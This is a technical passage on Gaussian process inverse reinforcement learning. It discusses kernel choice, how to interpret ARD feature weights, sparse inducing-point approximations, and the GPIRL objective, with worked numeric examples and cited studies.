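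Demonstrators' bad habits are a more common problem than the choice between two formulas. If a driver brakes too late on eight approaches out of ten, fitting a soft policy gives a $Q$ gap of log 4, or 1.39, in favour of braking late. More data of the same kind only make this estimate more certain. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* as a general tendency of maximum likelihood, which gives high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often.

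Small departures from the assumed model can matter too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that under the soft policy, two rewards that rank policies in nearly opposite ways can produce arbitrarily similar behaviour. For example, a $Q$ gap of 0.01 in favour of one action gives it a probability of 0.5025, and a gap of 0.01 against it gives 0.4975. With a thousand observations, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, far too large to tell the two apart. Skalse and Abate also show that even a tiny error in the discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to a reward that has almost nothing in common with the true one. GPIRL and both of Qiao and Beling's methods take these quantities as given.

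Such results describe the worst case over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards in advance might make these results less severe, but they leave open how much this would help. A Gaussian process over a few well-chosen features does something similar by making many strange rewards improbable. GPIRL's own tests are somewhat encouraging, since it did about as well with human demonstrations as with artificial ones drawn from the soft policy.

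Kim and colleagues propose replacing the probability model with a bound on how suboptimal each demonstrator might be. A reward function is acceptable if it puts the demonstrator's total reward at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible, and each further demonstrator narrows the set of acceptable functions. They construct cases in which this approach comes arbitrarily close to the right set while a maximum-entropy method, given the same information about each demonstrator's quality, keeps a fixed error. Because the constraints are linear, adding a similar allowance to Qiao and Beling's quadratic program would not make it harder to solve. But the approach requires fixing the scale of the reward and choosing $\epsilon$ beforehand, and too small an $\epsilon$ excludes the true reward.

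## Choosing the kernel and reading its feature weights

Demonstrations give evidence about the reward only in states that affected the demonstrator's choices. The kernel determines how much that evidence affects the reward estimates for other states. GPIRL learns part of the kernel, a weight for each feature, from the demonstrations. These weights can be misleading if read as a list of what the demonstrator cares about.

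### One weight per feature

GPIRL uses the automatic relevance determination (ARD) kernel:

$$k(x, x') = \beta \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \lambda_k (x_k - x'_k)^2\right)$$

Here $x_k$ and $x'_k$ are the values of feature $k$ in two states. The overall variance $\beta$ sets how large rewards tend to be. With $\beta = 1$, about 95% of them lie between −2 and 2 before any data arrive. The feature weight $\lambda_k$ is the inverse square of the feature's length scale, which is roughly the distance over which the reward changes noticeably. Setting $\beta$ and all the weights to 1 gives the squared exponential kernel used earlier.

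Suppose $\beta = 1$ and there are two features, speed with a weight of 1 and outside temperature with a weight of 0.01. The rewards of two states that differ only in speed, by 2, have a correlation of $e^{-2} = 0.135$. If the states instead differ only in temperature, by 2, the correlation is $e^{-0.02} = 0.980$. If the reward is known to be 1 in one state, the best estimate of the reward at the other speed is 0.135 with a standard deviation of 0.99, so knowing the first reward barely helps predict the second. At the other temperature, the estimate is 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so this difference in temperature is unlikely to change the reward much.

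The kernel is the exponential of a sum over features, so it is a product of one similarity per feature. Two states therefore share information only if they are close on every feature with a sizeable weight. The variance $\beta$ multiplies both $k_*$ and $K$, so it cancels in the posterior mean. It still affects fitting, because a small $\beta$ makes large rewards improbable.

*Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026) traces ARD to the Bayesian neural networks that David MacKay developed in the early 1990s, and explains why irrelevant features tend to lose their weight. A high weight allows for many reward functions, so each gets less probability. If the two states that differ by 2 in temperature both have a reward of 1, the log density of this pair of rewards, leaving out a constant, is 1.11 when temperature has a weight of 0.01 and −0.87 when it has a weight of 1. The lower weight makes the density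 about seven times higher. If the rewards were 1 and −1 instead, the log densities would be −48.9 and −1.1, strongly favouring the higher weight. GPIRL has to estimate the rewards as well as the weights, and adds a penalty that pushes the weights further towards zero.

In one of Cai's examples, 120 noisy observations came from a function that depended on only one of its two inputs. The fitted length scales were about 1.7 for the relevant input and 140 for the irrelevant one, which correspond to feature weights of 0.35 and 0.00005. Because the lower weight is still not exactly zero, ARD only ranks the features, and someone has to choose a cutoff. One method Cai describes is to add an artificial feature known to be irrelevant, such as a column of random numbers, and keep only the features that score clearly higher than it does.

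Qiao and Beling's kernel has a single scale $\kappa$ for all features. Apart from a noise term, it is $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa \lvert s - s' \rvert^2)$. Each action has its own $\kappa$, so the reward for braking can vary faster than the reward for accelerating, but within each action speed and temperature get the same weight. Suppose two states have the same speed but differ by 1 on each of ten irrelevant features. With $\kappa = 1$ their correlation is $e^{-5} = 0.007$, so the model treats them as almost unrelated. Lowering $\kappa$ to 0.1 raises the correlation to 0.61, but then two states that differ only by 2 in speed have a correlation of 0.82, which makes it hard for the model to give them very different rewards. Qiao and Beling's valley experiment did not reveal this weakness because both of its features matter.

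### Rewards with sharp edges

The ARD kernel assumes that the reward is smooth and varies at the same rate everywhere along a feature, but many rules have thresholds. Suppose that driving fast has a reward of −1 within two car-lengths of a police vehicle and 1 beyond that. With $\beta = 1$ and a weight of 1, the kernel gives the rewards at 1.95 and 2.05 car-lengths a correlation of 0.995. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of 0.10, so the true difference of 2 is twenty standard deviations.

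A weight of 400 would lower that correlation to 0.135, making the jump plausible. But the kernel depends only on the difference between two distances, so it would also treat 9.95 and 10.05 car-lengths as nearly unrelated, although nothing changes between them. The model would then need evidence about every tenth of a car-length.

Keeping the weight at 1 distorts the reward near the edge. Suppose the known rewards are −1 at distances of 0.5 and 1.5 car-lengths, and 1 at 2.5 and 3.5. The posterior mean at a distance of 3 is then 1.34, a third too high. A planner using this reward would try to stay about three car-lengths from the police, though the driver has no preference among distances beyond two.

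A rougher kernel helps only a little. One common choice, the Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2, has correlation $(1 + \sqrt{3}\,r)\,e^{-\sqrt{3}\,r}$, where $r$ is the weighted distance between the states. With this kernel, the jump from −1 to 1 is still about twelve standard deviations, and the reward still has to vary at the same rate everywhere.

Another option is to put the thresholds into the features. In one version of their tests, Levine and colleagues replaced each distance with yes-or-no features, such as whether an object was less than three cells away. A threshold then becomes a step from 0 to 1 on a single feature, which a high weight on that feature can accommodate. On a 32-by-32 grid, this turned four distances into 128 features. Extra features make weak effects harder to detect. Cai fitted an ARD model to 150 observations with three relevant inputs and a growing number of irrelevant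 ones. With 40 inputs in total, the two strongest were still easy to distinguish from the irrelevant ones, but the weakest was almost indistinguishable from them.

For continuous features, Levine and colleagues used a warped kernel. It passes each feature through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, before measuring how far apart two states are:

$$w_k(x_k) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(x_k - m_k)/c_k\big)}$$

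The difference $w_k(x_k) - w_k(x'_k)$ then replaces $x_k - x'_k$ in the ARD kernel, with a matching adjustment to the small noise term that GPIRL adds to the features. The curve is steepest at its centre $m_k$, and the scale $c_k$ sets how gradual the transition is. GPIRL learns $m_k$ and $c_k$ for every feature, along with the weights.

The table compares the two kernels for the police example, with $\beta = 1$. The warped kernel has a centre of 2, a scale of 0.1 and a weight of 16.

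| Distances compared (car-lengths) | Correlation, ordinary kernel | Correlation, warped kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.607 | 1.000 |
| 1.9 and 2.1 | 0.980 | 0.181 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.135 | 0.000 |
| 3 and 6 | 0.011 | 1.000 |

The ordinary kernel links the two sides of the threshold and separates distances that should have the same reward. With the warped kernel, a known reward at three car-lengths determines the estimate at every greater distance and has almost no effect on the estimate at one car-length.

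Warping the kernel allows more reward shapes than fitting a sigmoid to the reward. A fitted sigmoid, $r = a + b\,w(x)$, can only rise or only fall, whereas the warped kernel stretches the distance scale near the centre and lets the reward take any shape there. Suppose a driver likes to follow at exactly two car-lengths, so that the reward is 1 at a distance of 2 and 0 at distances of 1 and 3. No sigmoid can fit these values, but the sigmoid in the table maps the three distances to 0, 0.5 and 1, and a Gaussian process on that scale can pass through all three rewards. The jump can also depend on other features, so crossing the two-car-length line can matter at high speed and make no difference at low speed.

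The warped kernel can also represent gradual changes. When $c_k$ is large compared with the feature's range, the sigmoid is nearly linear near its centre, and the kernel behaves like an ordinary one with a weight of $\lambda_k / (16c_k^2)$. However, the warped kernel has only one region of fine detail per feature. Modelling a driver who follows one rule at two car-lengths and another at ten would require two such regions, which could be provided by including the distance as a feature twice.

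Learning the centre can be difficult. Suppose the scale has shrunk to 0.1 while the centre is still at 5, and the real threshold is at 2. A small movement of the centre changes $w$ at a distance of 2 by only about a trillionth of that movement, so the optimiser gets almost no signal that the centre is wrong. With this kernel, Levine and colleagues needed random restarts to find good solutions consistently. The weights also become harder to interpret, because a feature with a high weight has no effect if its centre lies far outside the feature's range of values.

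### Sums of kernels

Adding two kernels gives the kernel for the sum of two independent Gaussian processes. This makes it easy to combine a flexible reward with a simple trend. Levine and Koltun's method for continuous control allows a linear term of this kind:

$$r(x) = k_*^\top K^{-1}u + \theta^\top f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is a chosen set of features and $\theta$ contains their coefficients. If $f(x)$ is the same list of features $x$, and each coefficient has an independent Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$, this is the same as adding $\tau^2 \sum_k x_k x'_k$ to the ARD kernel.

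The linear term suits effects whose form is already known. For example, a robot arm's penalty for effort is often proportional to squared torque, so a single coefficient can represent it exactly, and the Gaussian process can model the rest. Outside the range of the demonstrations, the Gaussian process returns to its prior mean, but the linear term continues in the same direction. If every demonstration stays below 130 km/h and faster driving is better throughout that range, the linear term predicts that 200 km/h is better still.

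A modeller can also use a separate kernel for each feature and add them up. Suppose two states have the same speed but very different distances from the lane centre. Their rewards are uncorrelated under the ARD kernel but have a correlation of 0.5 under a sum of two kernels with equal variance, because the part of the reward that depends on speed is the same in both states. Evidence about speed therefore applies at every distance from the lane centre, so the model can learn from fewer demonstrations.

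But a sum of one-feature kernels cannot represent the police reward from the earlier table, for the same reason that a weighted sum of features cannot. Cai describes additive kernels that fix this by including products of two or more one-feature kernels, each group with its own variance. The variances show how much of the function comes from single features and how much from combinations.

### A comparison of kernels on simulated locomotion

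*Scalable Kernel Inverse Optimization* (Long, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, 2024) compares three kernels on demonstrations from simulated walking and running robots. The method, inverse optimisation, looks for a cost function that the demonstrated action minimises in each state. In the version tested, the cost is the squared size of the action plus a learned term. The best action is therefore the negative of a learned function of the state, adjusted where necessary to stay within the robot's limits.

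The Gaussian kernel is the squared exponential with one shared scale. The Laplacian kernel has a sharp point at zero distance, so it suits rougher functions. With the linear kernel, the action is a linear function of the state, except where limits apply. "Medium" demonstrations come from a less skilled controller than "expert" ones. The table gives the average score over 100 episodes and its standard deviation. The controller that produced the expert hopper demonstrations scored 108.5.

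| Demonstrations | Gaussian | Laplacian | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 51 ± 6.4 | 41 ± 5.1 | 24 ± 0.05 |
| Hopper, expert | 109.9 ± 0.4 | 71 ± 26.7 | 28 ± 0.5 |
| Walker, medium | 72 ± 14 | 43 ± 28.2 | −0.19 ± 0.006 |
| Walker, expert | 109.1 ± 0.3 | 103.1 ± 22.6 | −0.02 ± 0.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 32.4 ± 12.2 | 52 ± 10.5 | −0.8 ± 0.6 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 78.8 ± 24.9 | 59.1 ± 35.5 | 2.0 ± 3.1 |

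The Gaussian kernel did best on five of the six tasks, and the Laplacian was clearly better on the sixth, the medium half-cheetah data. The linear kernel failed almost completely on the walker and half-cheetah. Switching from a linear to a nonlinear kernel therefore made the largest difference, but the choice between the two nonlinear kernels also changed the score by up to 39 points.

These results are only indirect evidence about kernels for rewards. Long and colleagues learn which action to take in each state, not which states are valuable in the long run. Their method has no Gaussian-process prior, so it gives no measure of uncertainty, and all features share one scale, so it does not test separate feature weights. A reward with sharp edges can also produce a smooth function from states to actions, as when a driver starts braking well before a speed camera.

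### Reading the weights as relevance

A feature's weight depends on its units of measurement. If distance in tens of metres has a weight of 1, the same kernel with distance in metres has a weight of 0.01. The weights for speed and temperature in the opening example could therefore describe two equally important features measured in different units. In GPIRL, the units also affect the fit, because the sparsity penalty for each feature, $\log(\lambda_k + 1)$, is 0.69 for a weight of 1 and 0.01 for a weight of 0.01.

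Cai recommends rescaling every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before fitting. This makes the weights easier to compare, but they then depend on which states the modeller used to calculate the standard deviations. Rare yes-or-no features are also a problem, because rescaling moves their two values far apart. If police are near in 1% of states, for example, that feature has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so "yes" and "no" end up about 10 units apart.

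Even when features have comparable units, the weight mostly reflects how much the reward curves along a feature. Under the ARD kernel, the expected squared slope along feature $k$ is $\beta\lambda_k$, and the expected squared second derivative is $3\beta\lambda_k^2$. A steep straight line has no curvature, so the kernel matches it best with a large $\beta$ and a small $\lambda_k$. In the opening example, a weight of 0.01 gave a typical reward difference of only 0.2 between states whose temperatures differed by 2. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 100 with the same weight increases that difference to 2.

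Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes*, tested this with eight inputs whose effects ranged from almost a straight line to a full sine wave. Each effect had the same variance, so all eight inputs were equally relevant in terms of squared error. They fitted an ARD model to 300 noisy observations and repeated the test on 200 data sets. They measured each input's importance by one over its length scale, and on average the inputs with nearly linear effects appeared far less important than the others. Feature weights are the squares of these inverse length scales, so they would widen the gap.

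A driver who dislikes every extra minute of travel equally has a linear preference about time. Time could then get a low weight even if it is the driver's main concern, and dropping the low-weight features would remove it. Piironen and Vehtari criticize using separate length scales to measure relevance, but they do not object to the length scales themselves, which often improve the fit.

The data may also determine the weights poorly even when they determine the predictions well. Cai cites a 2004 proof by Hao Zhang about the exponential kernel $\sigma^2 e^{-d/\phi}$, where $d$ is distance, $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\phi$ is the range. Samples from a fixed region, however dense, can determine only the ratio $\sigma^2/\phi$. For example, function values at two points 0.1 apart typically differ by 0.44 when the variance and range are both 1, and by 0.45 when both are 10. The proof does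 not cover the squared exponential kernel, but Cai notes that fits with nearly identical predictions often have visibly different length scales. The ranking of the features tends to be more stable than the length scales themselves.

When two features vary together in the demonstrations, the data may not determine how to split the weight between them. The highway features in GPIRL's tests include the distance to the nearest police vehicle ahead in the same lane and the distance to the nearest one ahead in any lane. These are equal whenever the nearest one is in the same lane. If they were equal in every demonstration, only the sum of their weights would affect the fit, so weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 would fit equally well. The sparsity penalty favors putting all the weight on one feature, but it is the same for either feature. The split affects predictions on a new road where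 the features differ. Suppose two states differ by 2 in the same-lane distance and have the same any-lane distance. The correlation between their rewards is 0.135 if the same-lane feature has all the weight, 0.368 if the features share it equally, and 1 if the any-lane feature has it all.

Separate weights also hide preferences about combinations of features. Suppose a driver cares only about the difference between the car's speed and the speed of traffic. A state where both speeds are 1 has the same reward as a state where both are 5, but an ARD kernel with weights of 1 gives them a correlation of about one in ten million. The learned weights would show that both speeds matter, but not that only their difference does. Replacing the weights with a full matrix allows the kernel to represent such combinations, but with twenty features this means learning 210 numbers instead of 20. Learning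 new features from the data is a more flexible solution.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a feature can matter to the demonstrator without affecting the demonstrations. Suppose a driver enjoys sunshine, which adds the same amount to the reward whatever the car does. The driver's actions cannot change the weather, so sunshine raises the $Q$ values of all actions equally and cancels from the action probabilities. The demonstrations would then provide no evidence for GPIRL to give sunshine any weight. A low weight may therefore mean only that the feature did not affect the choices in the recorded situations.

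A more direct way to measure relevance is to change a feature and see how much the prediction changes. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017) propose two such measures in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis*. Their KL method moves each data point slightly along one feature and measures how much the predictive distribution changes. With Gaussian noise and constant variance, this reduces to the slope of the predicted mean divided by the predictive standard deviation. Their VAR method varies the feature over its likely values, given the other features, and calculates the variance of the predicted mean. Both methods average these values over the data points and need no refitting.

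In the eight-input test, both methods scored all the inputs almost equally when the inputs were Gaussian. With evenly spread inputs, they still favoured inputs with more nonlinear effects, but much less than ARD, which scored half of the inputs close to zero. Paananen and colleagues then used all three rankings to choose variables for smaller models on five real data sets, with 50 random splits of each. Their methods led to better predictions than ARD, mainly in models limited to three or four variables. Their rankings also varied less between splits. On the Boston housing data, ARD's top choice was divided almost evenly among three variables, while both new methods picked the same variable in most splits.

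Slopes can also mislead. Suppose the reward is 2 × speed + 0.2 sin(5 × distance), with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. Speed accounts for 63 times as much of the variance in reward as distance does. The average squared slope is 4 for speed and 0.47 for distance, so a slope-based score ranks the features correctly but greatly understates the difference. A higher-frequency sine term could reverse the order. The VAR method avoids this problem because it measures how far the prediction moves, but it can give low scores to two important features that move together, because each has little room to vary once the other is fixed.

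None of these scores shows which features interact, as speed and police distance do. *Uncertainty-aware Sensitivity Analysis Using Rényi Divergences* (2019) presents a related measure that can rank interactions as well as single features. The measure's interaction rankings varied less between resampled data sets than those of many alternatives.

Piironen and Vehtari's solution is to fit a model with all the features, then look for a smaller model whose predictions are as close as possible to the full model's. In their eight-input test, leaving out any one input caused about the same loss on average, as it should. The method is slower because it fits many smaller models. All these experiments used ordinary prediction tasks with observed outputs. For a learned reward, the comparable test would be to remove a feature, find the best policy under the reduced reward, and measure how much reward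 that policy loses under the full reward function. This would detect a strong linear preference whatever the feature's weight, and would ignore features that have no effect on behaviour.

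## Choosing the inducing points

GPIRL directly learns the rewards at a small set of inducing points, which are locations in feature space, and uses the kernel to calculate all other rewards from those. The choice of points affects how long fitting takes and which rewards the method can represent.

### The cost of using every state

The simplest choice is to put an inducing point at the features of every state, but this is slow when there are many states. Each step of the optimisation changes the feature weights and therefore every kernel value, so the program has to rebuild the kernel matrix and invert it again. With $m$ inducing points and $d$ features, building the matrix takes time proportional to $dm^2$ and inverting it takes time proportional to $m^3$. A 32-by-32 grid has 1,024 states, so each inversion takes about $10^9$ operations if all of them are used, compared with about $10^6$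 for 100 inducing points. Solving for the soft policy on the same grid takes roughly 512,000 updates, so with 1,024 points the program would spend nearly all its time on inversion.

The remaining states enter through a second matrix, which holds the kernel value between each state and each inducing point. For 100 points on this grid, it has 102,400 entries, and it grows only linearly with the number of states. Inducing points reduce only the kernel calculations, and GPIRL still has to solve for the soft policy again for each reward it tries.

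### From an integral to a single reward function

Let $X_u$ be the locations of the inducing points, $u$ the rewards there, $\theta$ the hyperparameters (the kernel's adjustable settings) and $r$ the rewards of all the states. The aim is to find the most probable $u$ and $\theta$ given the demonstrations $D$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(u,\theta \mid D, X_u) \propto \left[\int P(D \mid r)\, P(r \mid u, \theta, X_u)\, dr\right] P(u,\theta \mid X_u)$$

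The first factor is the likelihood under the soft policy, and the last is the prior. The middle factor, the training conditional, is the distribution of all the states' rewards given the rewards at the inducing points. It follows from the formulas for a single new point, applied to every state at once:

$$r \mid u \sim \mathcal{N}\left(K_{ru}^\top K_{uu}^{-1} u,\;\; K_{rr} - K_{ru}^\top K_{uu}^{-1} K_{ru}\right)$$

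Here $K_{uu}$ holds the kernel values between inducing points, $K_{rr}$ those between states, and $K_{ru}$ those between inducing points and states. $K_{ru}$ has one row per inducing point and one column per state.

The integral has no closed form and averages the likelihood over all reward functions that agree with $u$ at the inducing points. On the grid it runs over 1,024 dimensions, and each evaluation of the likelihood requires solving for the soft policy.

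Levine and colleagues remove the integral by setting the covariance of the training conditional to zero, an approximation known as the deterministic training conditional (DTC). All the probability then sits on one reward function, the posterior mean, and averaging over a single function just means evaluating the likelihood there:

$$r = K_{ru}^\top K_{uu}^{-1} u$$

$$\log P(D, u, \theta \mid X_u) = \log P\left(D \mid r = K_{ru}^\top K_{uu}^{-1} u\right) + \log P(u, \theta \mid X_u)$$

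The optimiser can now try values for $u$ and $\theta$, calculate $r$ by matrix multiplication, solve for the soft policy and add up the log probabilities of the demonstrated actions. Levine and colleagues justify the approximation by noting that they would use the posterior mean to predict rewards in a new environment anyway. If every state has an inducing point, the approximation changes nothing, because the covariance is already zero.

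### What the fit ignores

In the earlier police example, with known rewards at distances 0 and 2 (in units of ten metres), the predicted reward had a standard deviation of 0.42 at distance 1.5 and 1.00 at distance 5. If the two known points are the inducing points, DTC treats both predictions as exact during fitting, although the second is almost a pure guess.

Suppose the inducing rewards imply a $Q$ gap of 0.5 between two actions, with a standard deviation of 1, and the demonstrator takes the better action ten times out of ten. Under DTC, which treats the gap as exactly 0.5, the probability of these choices is 0.9%. Averaging over the possible gaps raises it to 6.4%, because the gap might be 2 or 3. DTC can make the choices more probable only by changing the kernel settings or the rewards at the inducing points, even if those points are far from the states in question. Evidence about one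 part of the road can therefore distort the reward elsewhere.

Other approximations keep more of the covariance. *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression* (Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen, 2005) shows that many existing methods for ordinary regression differ mainly in how much of it they keep. The fully independent training conditional (FITC), which Edward Snelson and Zoubin Ghahramani had recently proposed, keeps the variance at each data point but drops the covariances between points. The table shows the results of both approximations on the police example.

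| Training conditional | Variance at 1.5 | Variance at 5 | Covariance between 5 and 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| FITC | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0 |
| DTC | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In regression with $n$ data points and $m$ inducing points, DTC and FITC both take time proportional to $nm^2$. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen therefore see no computational reason to prefer DTC, the cruder approximation, and advise thinking carefully before using it.

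That advice doesn't transfer directly to GPIRL. In regression, each observation depends on one function value plus Gaussian noise, so the integral has a closed form even when the variance is kept. In GPIRL, a demonstrated action depends on the rewards of many states through the soft value function, so keeping any variance makes the integral intractable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* makes the same trade-off in its layered model. It uses DTC for the reward to make the integral manageable, and FITC for the learned features.

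### Variational inducing points

The current standard in regression is a variational method that Michalis Titsias introduced in 2009. It keeps the exact training conditional and learns a Gaussian distribution over $u$, choosing the one that brings the approximate posterior as close as possible to the true one. As *Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling* (2026) explains, it approximates the posterior, whereas earlier sparse methods changed the prior. For $n$ observations $y$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the objective is

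$$\log \mathcal{N}\left(y \mid 0,\, Q + \sigma^2 I\right) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(k_{ii} - q_{ii}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the part of the prior covariance that the inducing points explain, and $k_{ii} - q_{ii}$ is the variance they leave unexplained at data point $i$. The first term is the log likelihood under DTC. The second penalises poor coverage. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, an observation at distance 1.5 in the police example costs 0.9, and one at distance 5 costs 5.0.

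*Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations* (Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen, 2016) notes that DTC, which lacks this penalty, can grossly overestimate how well the model explains the data. GPIRL's objective also lacks the penalty, so it doesn't directly discourage a kernel that leaves most states unexplained.

Bauer and colleagues also found problems with FITC. In one test, they put an inducing point on each of 100 data points, which makes both FITC and the variational method exact, and then let an optimiser adjust everything. The variational solution did not change, but under FITC the optimiser moved several inducing points on top of one another. This lowered the negative log marginal likelihood from 33.9 to 28.4 but moved the solution away from the correct one. FITC can use the unexplained variance as extra noise wherever the data are hard to fit, so its objective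 sometimes rewards poor coverage. *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2020) nevertheless argues that FITC's predictive distribution is more accurate than the variational one.

The variational method is harder to optimise, which can affect the feature weights. On a benchmark with 32 inputs and 7,168 training cases, a full Gaussian process fitted to 2,048 of them identified four relevant inputs. FITC identified the same four with 40 inducing points. The variational method missed them when it learned the inducing locations and kernel settings together, and its prediction error was 0.98, compared with 0.21 for the full model. When it started from FITC's solution, it identified all four and its error fell to 0.21. Bauer and colleagues still recommend the variational method, with careful initialisation and random restarts.

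Too few inducing points also make the variational method underfit. Titsias (2025), in *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*, and Bui, Ashman and Turner (2025), in *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes*, reduce this underfitting with the same new objective. It replaces each point's penalty with $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + (k_{ii} - q_{ii})/\sigma^2\right)$, which lowers the two penalties in the police example from 0.9 and 5.0 to about 0.5 and 1.2. The amount of computation stays the same.

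Dilkas (2019), in *Variational Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, applies the original variational approach to GPIRL's model. This approach keeps the variance between inducing points and learns a Gaussian distribution over $u$ instead of a single best value. The average soft value over all the possible rewards has no formula, but Dilkas proves that its derivative equals the average of the derivatives wherever it exists, so the gradient can be estimated from sampled rewards. Each sample requires its own soft policy, so 50 samples would require about 50 times as much planning. Dilkas tried the method only on tiny problems, one of them with three states. The learned covariances differed between clear and noisy demonstrations but did not reflect the number of demonstrations. Dilkas shows that DTC is avoidable in principle, but these results are weak evidence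 that the alternative is worth the extra computation on a realistic problem.

### Where to put the points

Levine and colleagues put inducing points at every state on the demonstrated paths, then add random states until they reach a chosen total. In a poster on the method, they say that any feature values will work if they cover the reward function well, and that the visited states alone are often enough.

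The visited states are a sensible start because the demonstrator's choices depend on the rewards there, but those choices also depend on the rewards of states the demonstrator avoided. Suppose a driver never goes near the police and the only inducing point is at distance 3. The kernel value between distances 3 and 0 is 0.011, so predicting a reward of −1 next to the police car would require a reward of −90 at the inducing point. With a prior variance of 1, that is practically impossible, and the learned reward near the police stays close to zero. Adding a random state near a police car lets the model represent the low reward.

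However, random states don't add evidence. Oh points out in *Gaussian Process Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that expert demonstrations often cluster where the reward is high, so the method learns low rewards inaccurately. Oh and colleagues address this by including demonstrations of what not to do, which provide information about low-reward regions that rearranging the inducing points could not.

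With many demonstrations, there can be too many visited states to use them all as inducing points. In Levine and colleagues' largest grid-world test, 128 paths of eight steps made 1,024 visits, as many as there were states. Paths often overlap, so there would be fewer distinct states, but there could still be enough to lose much of the saving. A modeller can reduce the number, for example by clustering the states' features and keeping one state per cluster. This also removes near-duplicates, since these can make the kernel matrix impossible to invert.

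Another option is to learn the locations. Snelson and Ghahramani no longer required inducing points to come from the data, which turned a search over subsets into a continuous optimisation. Points can then move to wherever they are most useful, such as the edge of a region with low reward. But with 100 points and 20 features, this adds 2,000 coordinates to the 100 rewards and 21 kernel settings that GPIRL already learns. According to *Efficient Gaussian process learning via subspace projections* (2026), the extra parameters bias the kernel settings, and the method saves time only on large enough data sets.

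Overfitting is a particular concern if GPIRL learns the locations of its inducing points. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen consider it sound to learn locations by maximising the marginal likelihood, which averages over the unknown function values, but warn that maximising the posterior can overfit. Their warning is relevant because GPIRL estimates the single most probable $u$. Its prior on the kernel settings also depends on the inducing points staying fixed. Levine and colleagues left better selection methods to future work.

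### How many points are enough

The number of inducing points needed depends more on the complexity of the reward than on the number of states. Levine and colleagues give the example of a reward with two constant regions, which in principle needs only two well-placed points. This works only if the kernel treats all the states in a region as nearly identical. In the earlier example, the threshold is at two car-lengths from the police and the inducing points are at one and three car-lengths. The warped kernel predicts the correct reward of 1.00 at ten car-lengths. The ordinary kernel with a weight of 1 predicts 0.16 at five car-lengths and 0.00 at ten, so it needs more points to keep the reward from falling back to zero.

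The number of relevant features matters even more. If covering one feature takes five points, a regular grid needs 25 points for two features, 125 for three and 625 for four. Features with weights near zero need no coverage, but the modeller doesn't know which these are before fitting.

Poor coverage typically appears as a learned reward that is flat and close to zero across a whole region of feature space. Since a reward can really be zero there, a better check is to calculate how much of the prior variance the inducing points leave unexplained at each state:

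$$1 - \frac{k_*^\top K_{uu}^{-1} k_*}{\beta}$$

Here $k_*$ holds the kernel values between that state and the inducing points, and $\beta$ is the overall variance. The result is 0 at an inducing point and close to 1 far from all of them. It depends only on the features and the kernel, so it is easy to calculate even for states that no demonstration visited.

This check is most useful after fitting, because coverage changes with the feature weights. Halfway between two inducing points that are one unit apart, the unexplained share is 3% with a feature weight of 1 and 96% with a weight of 16. Points that covered the features well at the start may therefore leave large gaps once fitting has increased a feature's weight.

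Another test is to refit with twice as many points and see whether the resulting policy changes. The likelihood of held-out demonstrations can also be compared across different numbers of points, and if it keeps rising as the number grows, the smaller set was too sparse. GPIRL's objective is a poor guide to the right number because it includes the probability density of $u$, and densities over 100 and 200 rewards are not comparable.

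## Fitting the rewards and the kernel together

Once the inducing points are fixed, GPIRL optimises the rewards $u$ at those points and the kernel's hyperparameters together. With 100 points and 20 features, this means optimising 121 numbers. The method is simple to program, but without extra terms in the objective, the optimum would be a reward that does not explain the demonstrations.

### The objective

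Let $K$ be the kernel matrix between the inducing points. Leaving out a constant, Levine and colleagues maximise

$$\underbrace{\sum_{i,t}\big(Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})-V(s_{i,t})\big)}_{\text{demonstrations}}\;\underbrace{-\tfrac12 u^\top K^{-1}u-\tfrac12\log\lvert K\rvert}_{\text{Gaussian-process prior}}\;\underbrace{-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(K^{-2})-\sum_k\log(\lambda_k+1)}_{\text{hyperparameter prior}}$$

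where $Q$ and $V$ come from the soft policy for the posterior-mean reward $r = K_{ru}^\top K^{-1}u$.

The demonstration term is highest when the reward makes the demonstrated actions probable. The term $-\tfrac12 u^\top K^{-1}u$ penalises rewards that are implausible under the kernel because they are large compared with $\beta$ or differ between points with similar features. For two points with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the penalty is 0.53 for rewards of 1 and 1, and 10 for rewards of 1 and −1.

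The determinant $\lvert K\rvert$ measures how wide a range of rewards the kernel allows, so the term $-\tfrac12\log\lvert K\rvert$ lowers the feature weights unless the demonstrations require rewards that vary with a feature. The hyperparameter prior keeps this trade-off from becoming degenerate and pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

Suppose a driver chooses ten times between two destinations, each of which ends the trip, and picks the first one nine times. There is one inducing point at each destination, $\beta$ is 1, and there is no discounting. The reward gap that best fits the demonstrations alone is log 9, or 2.20. Adding $-\tfrac12 u^\top K^{-1}u$ reduces the best gap to 1.54 if the two rewards are independent under the kernel, and to 1.24 if their correlation is 0.5.

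### The algorithm

1. Choose the inducing points and starting values for $u$, $\beta$ and the feature weights.
2. Build $K$ and $K_{ru}$ from the current hyperparameters.
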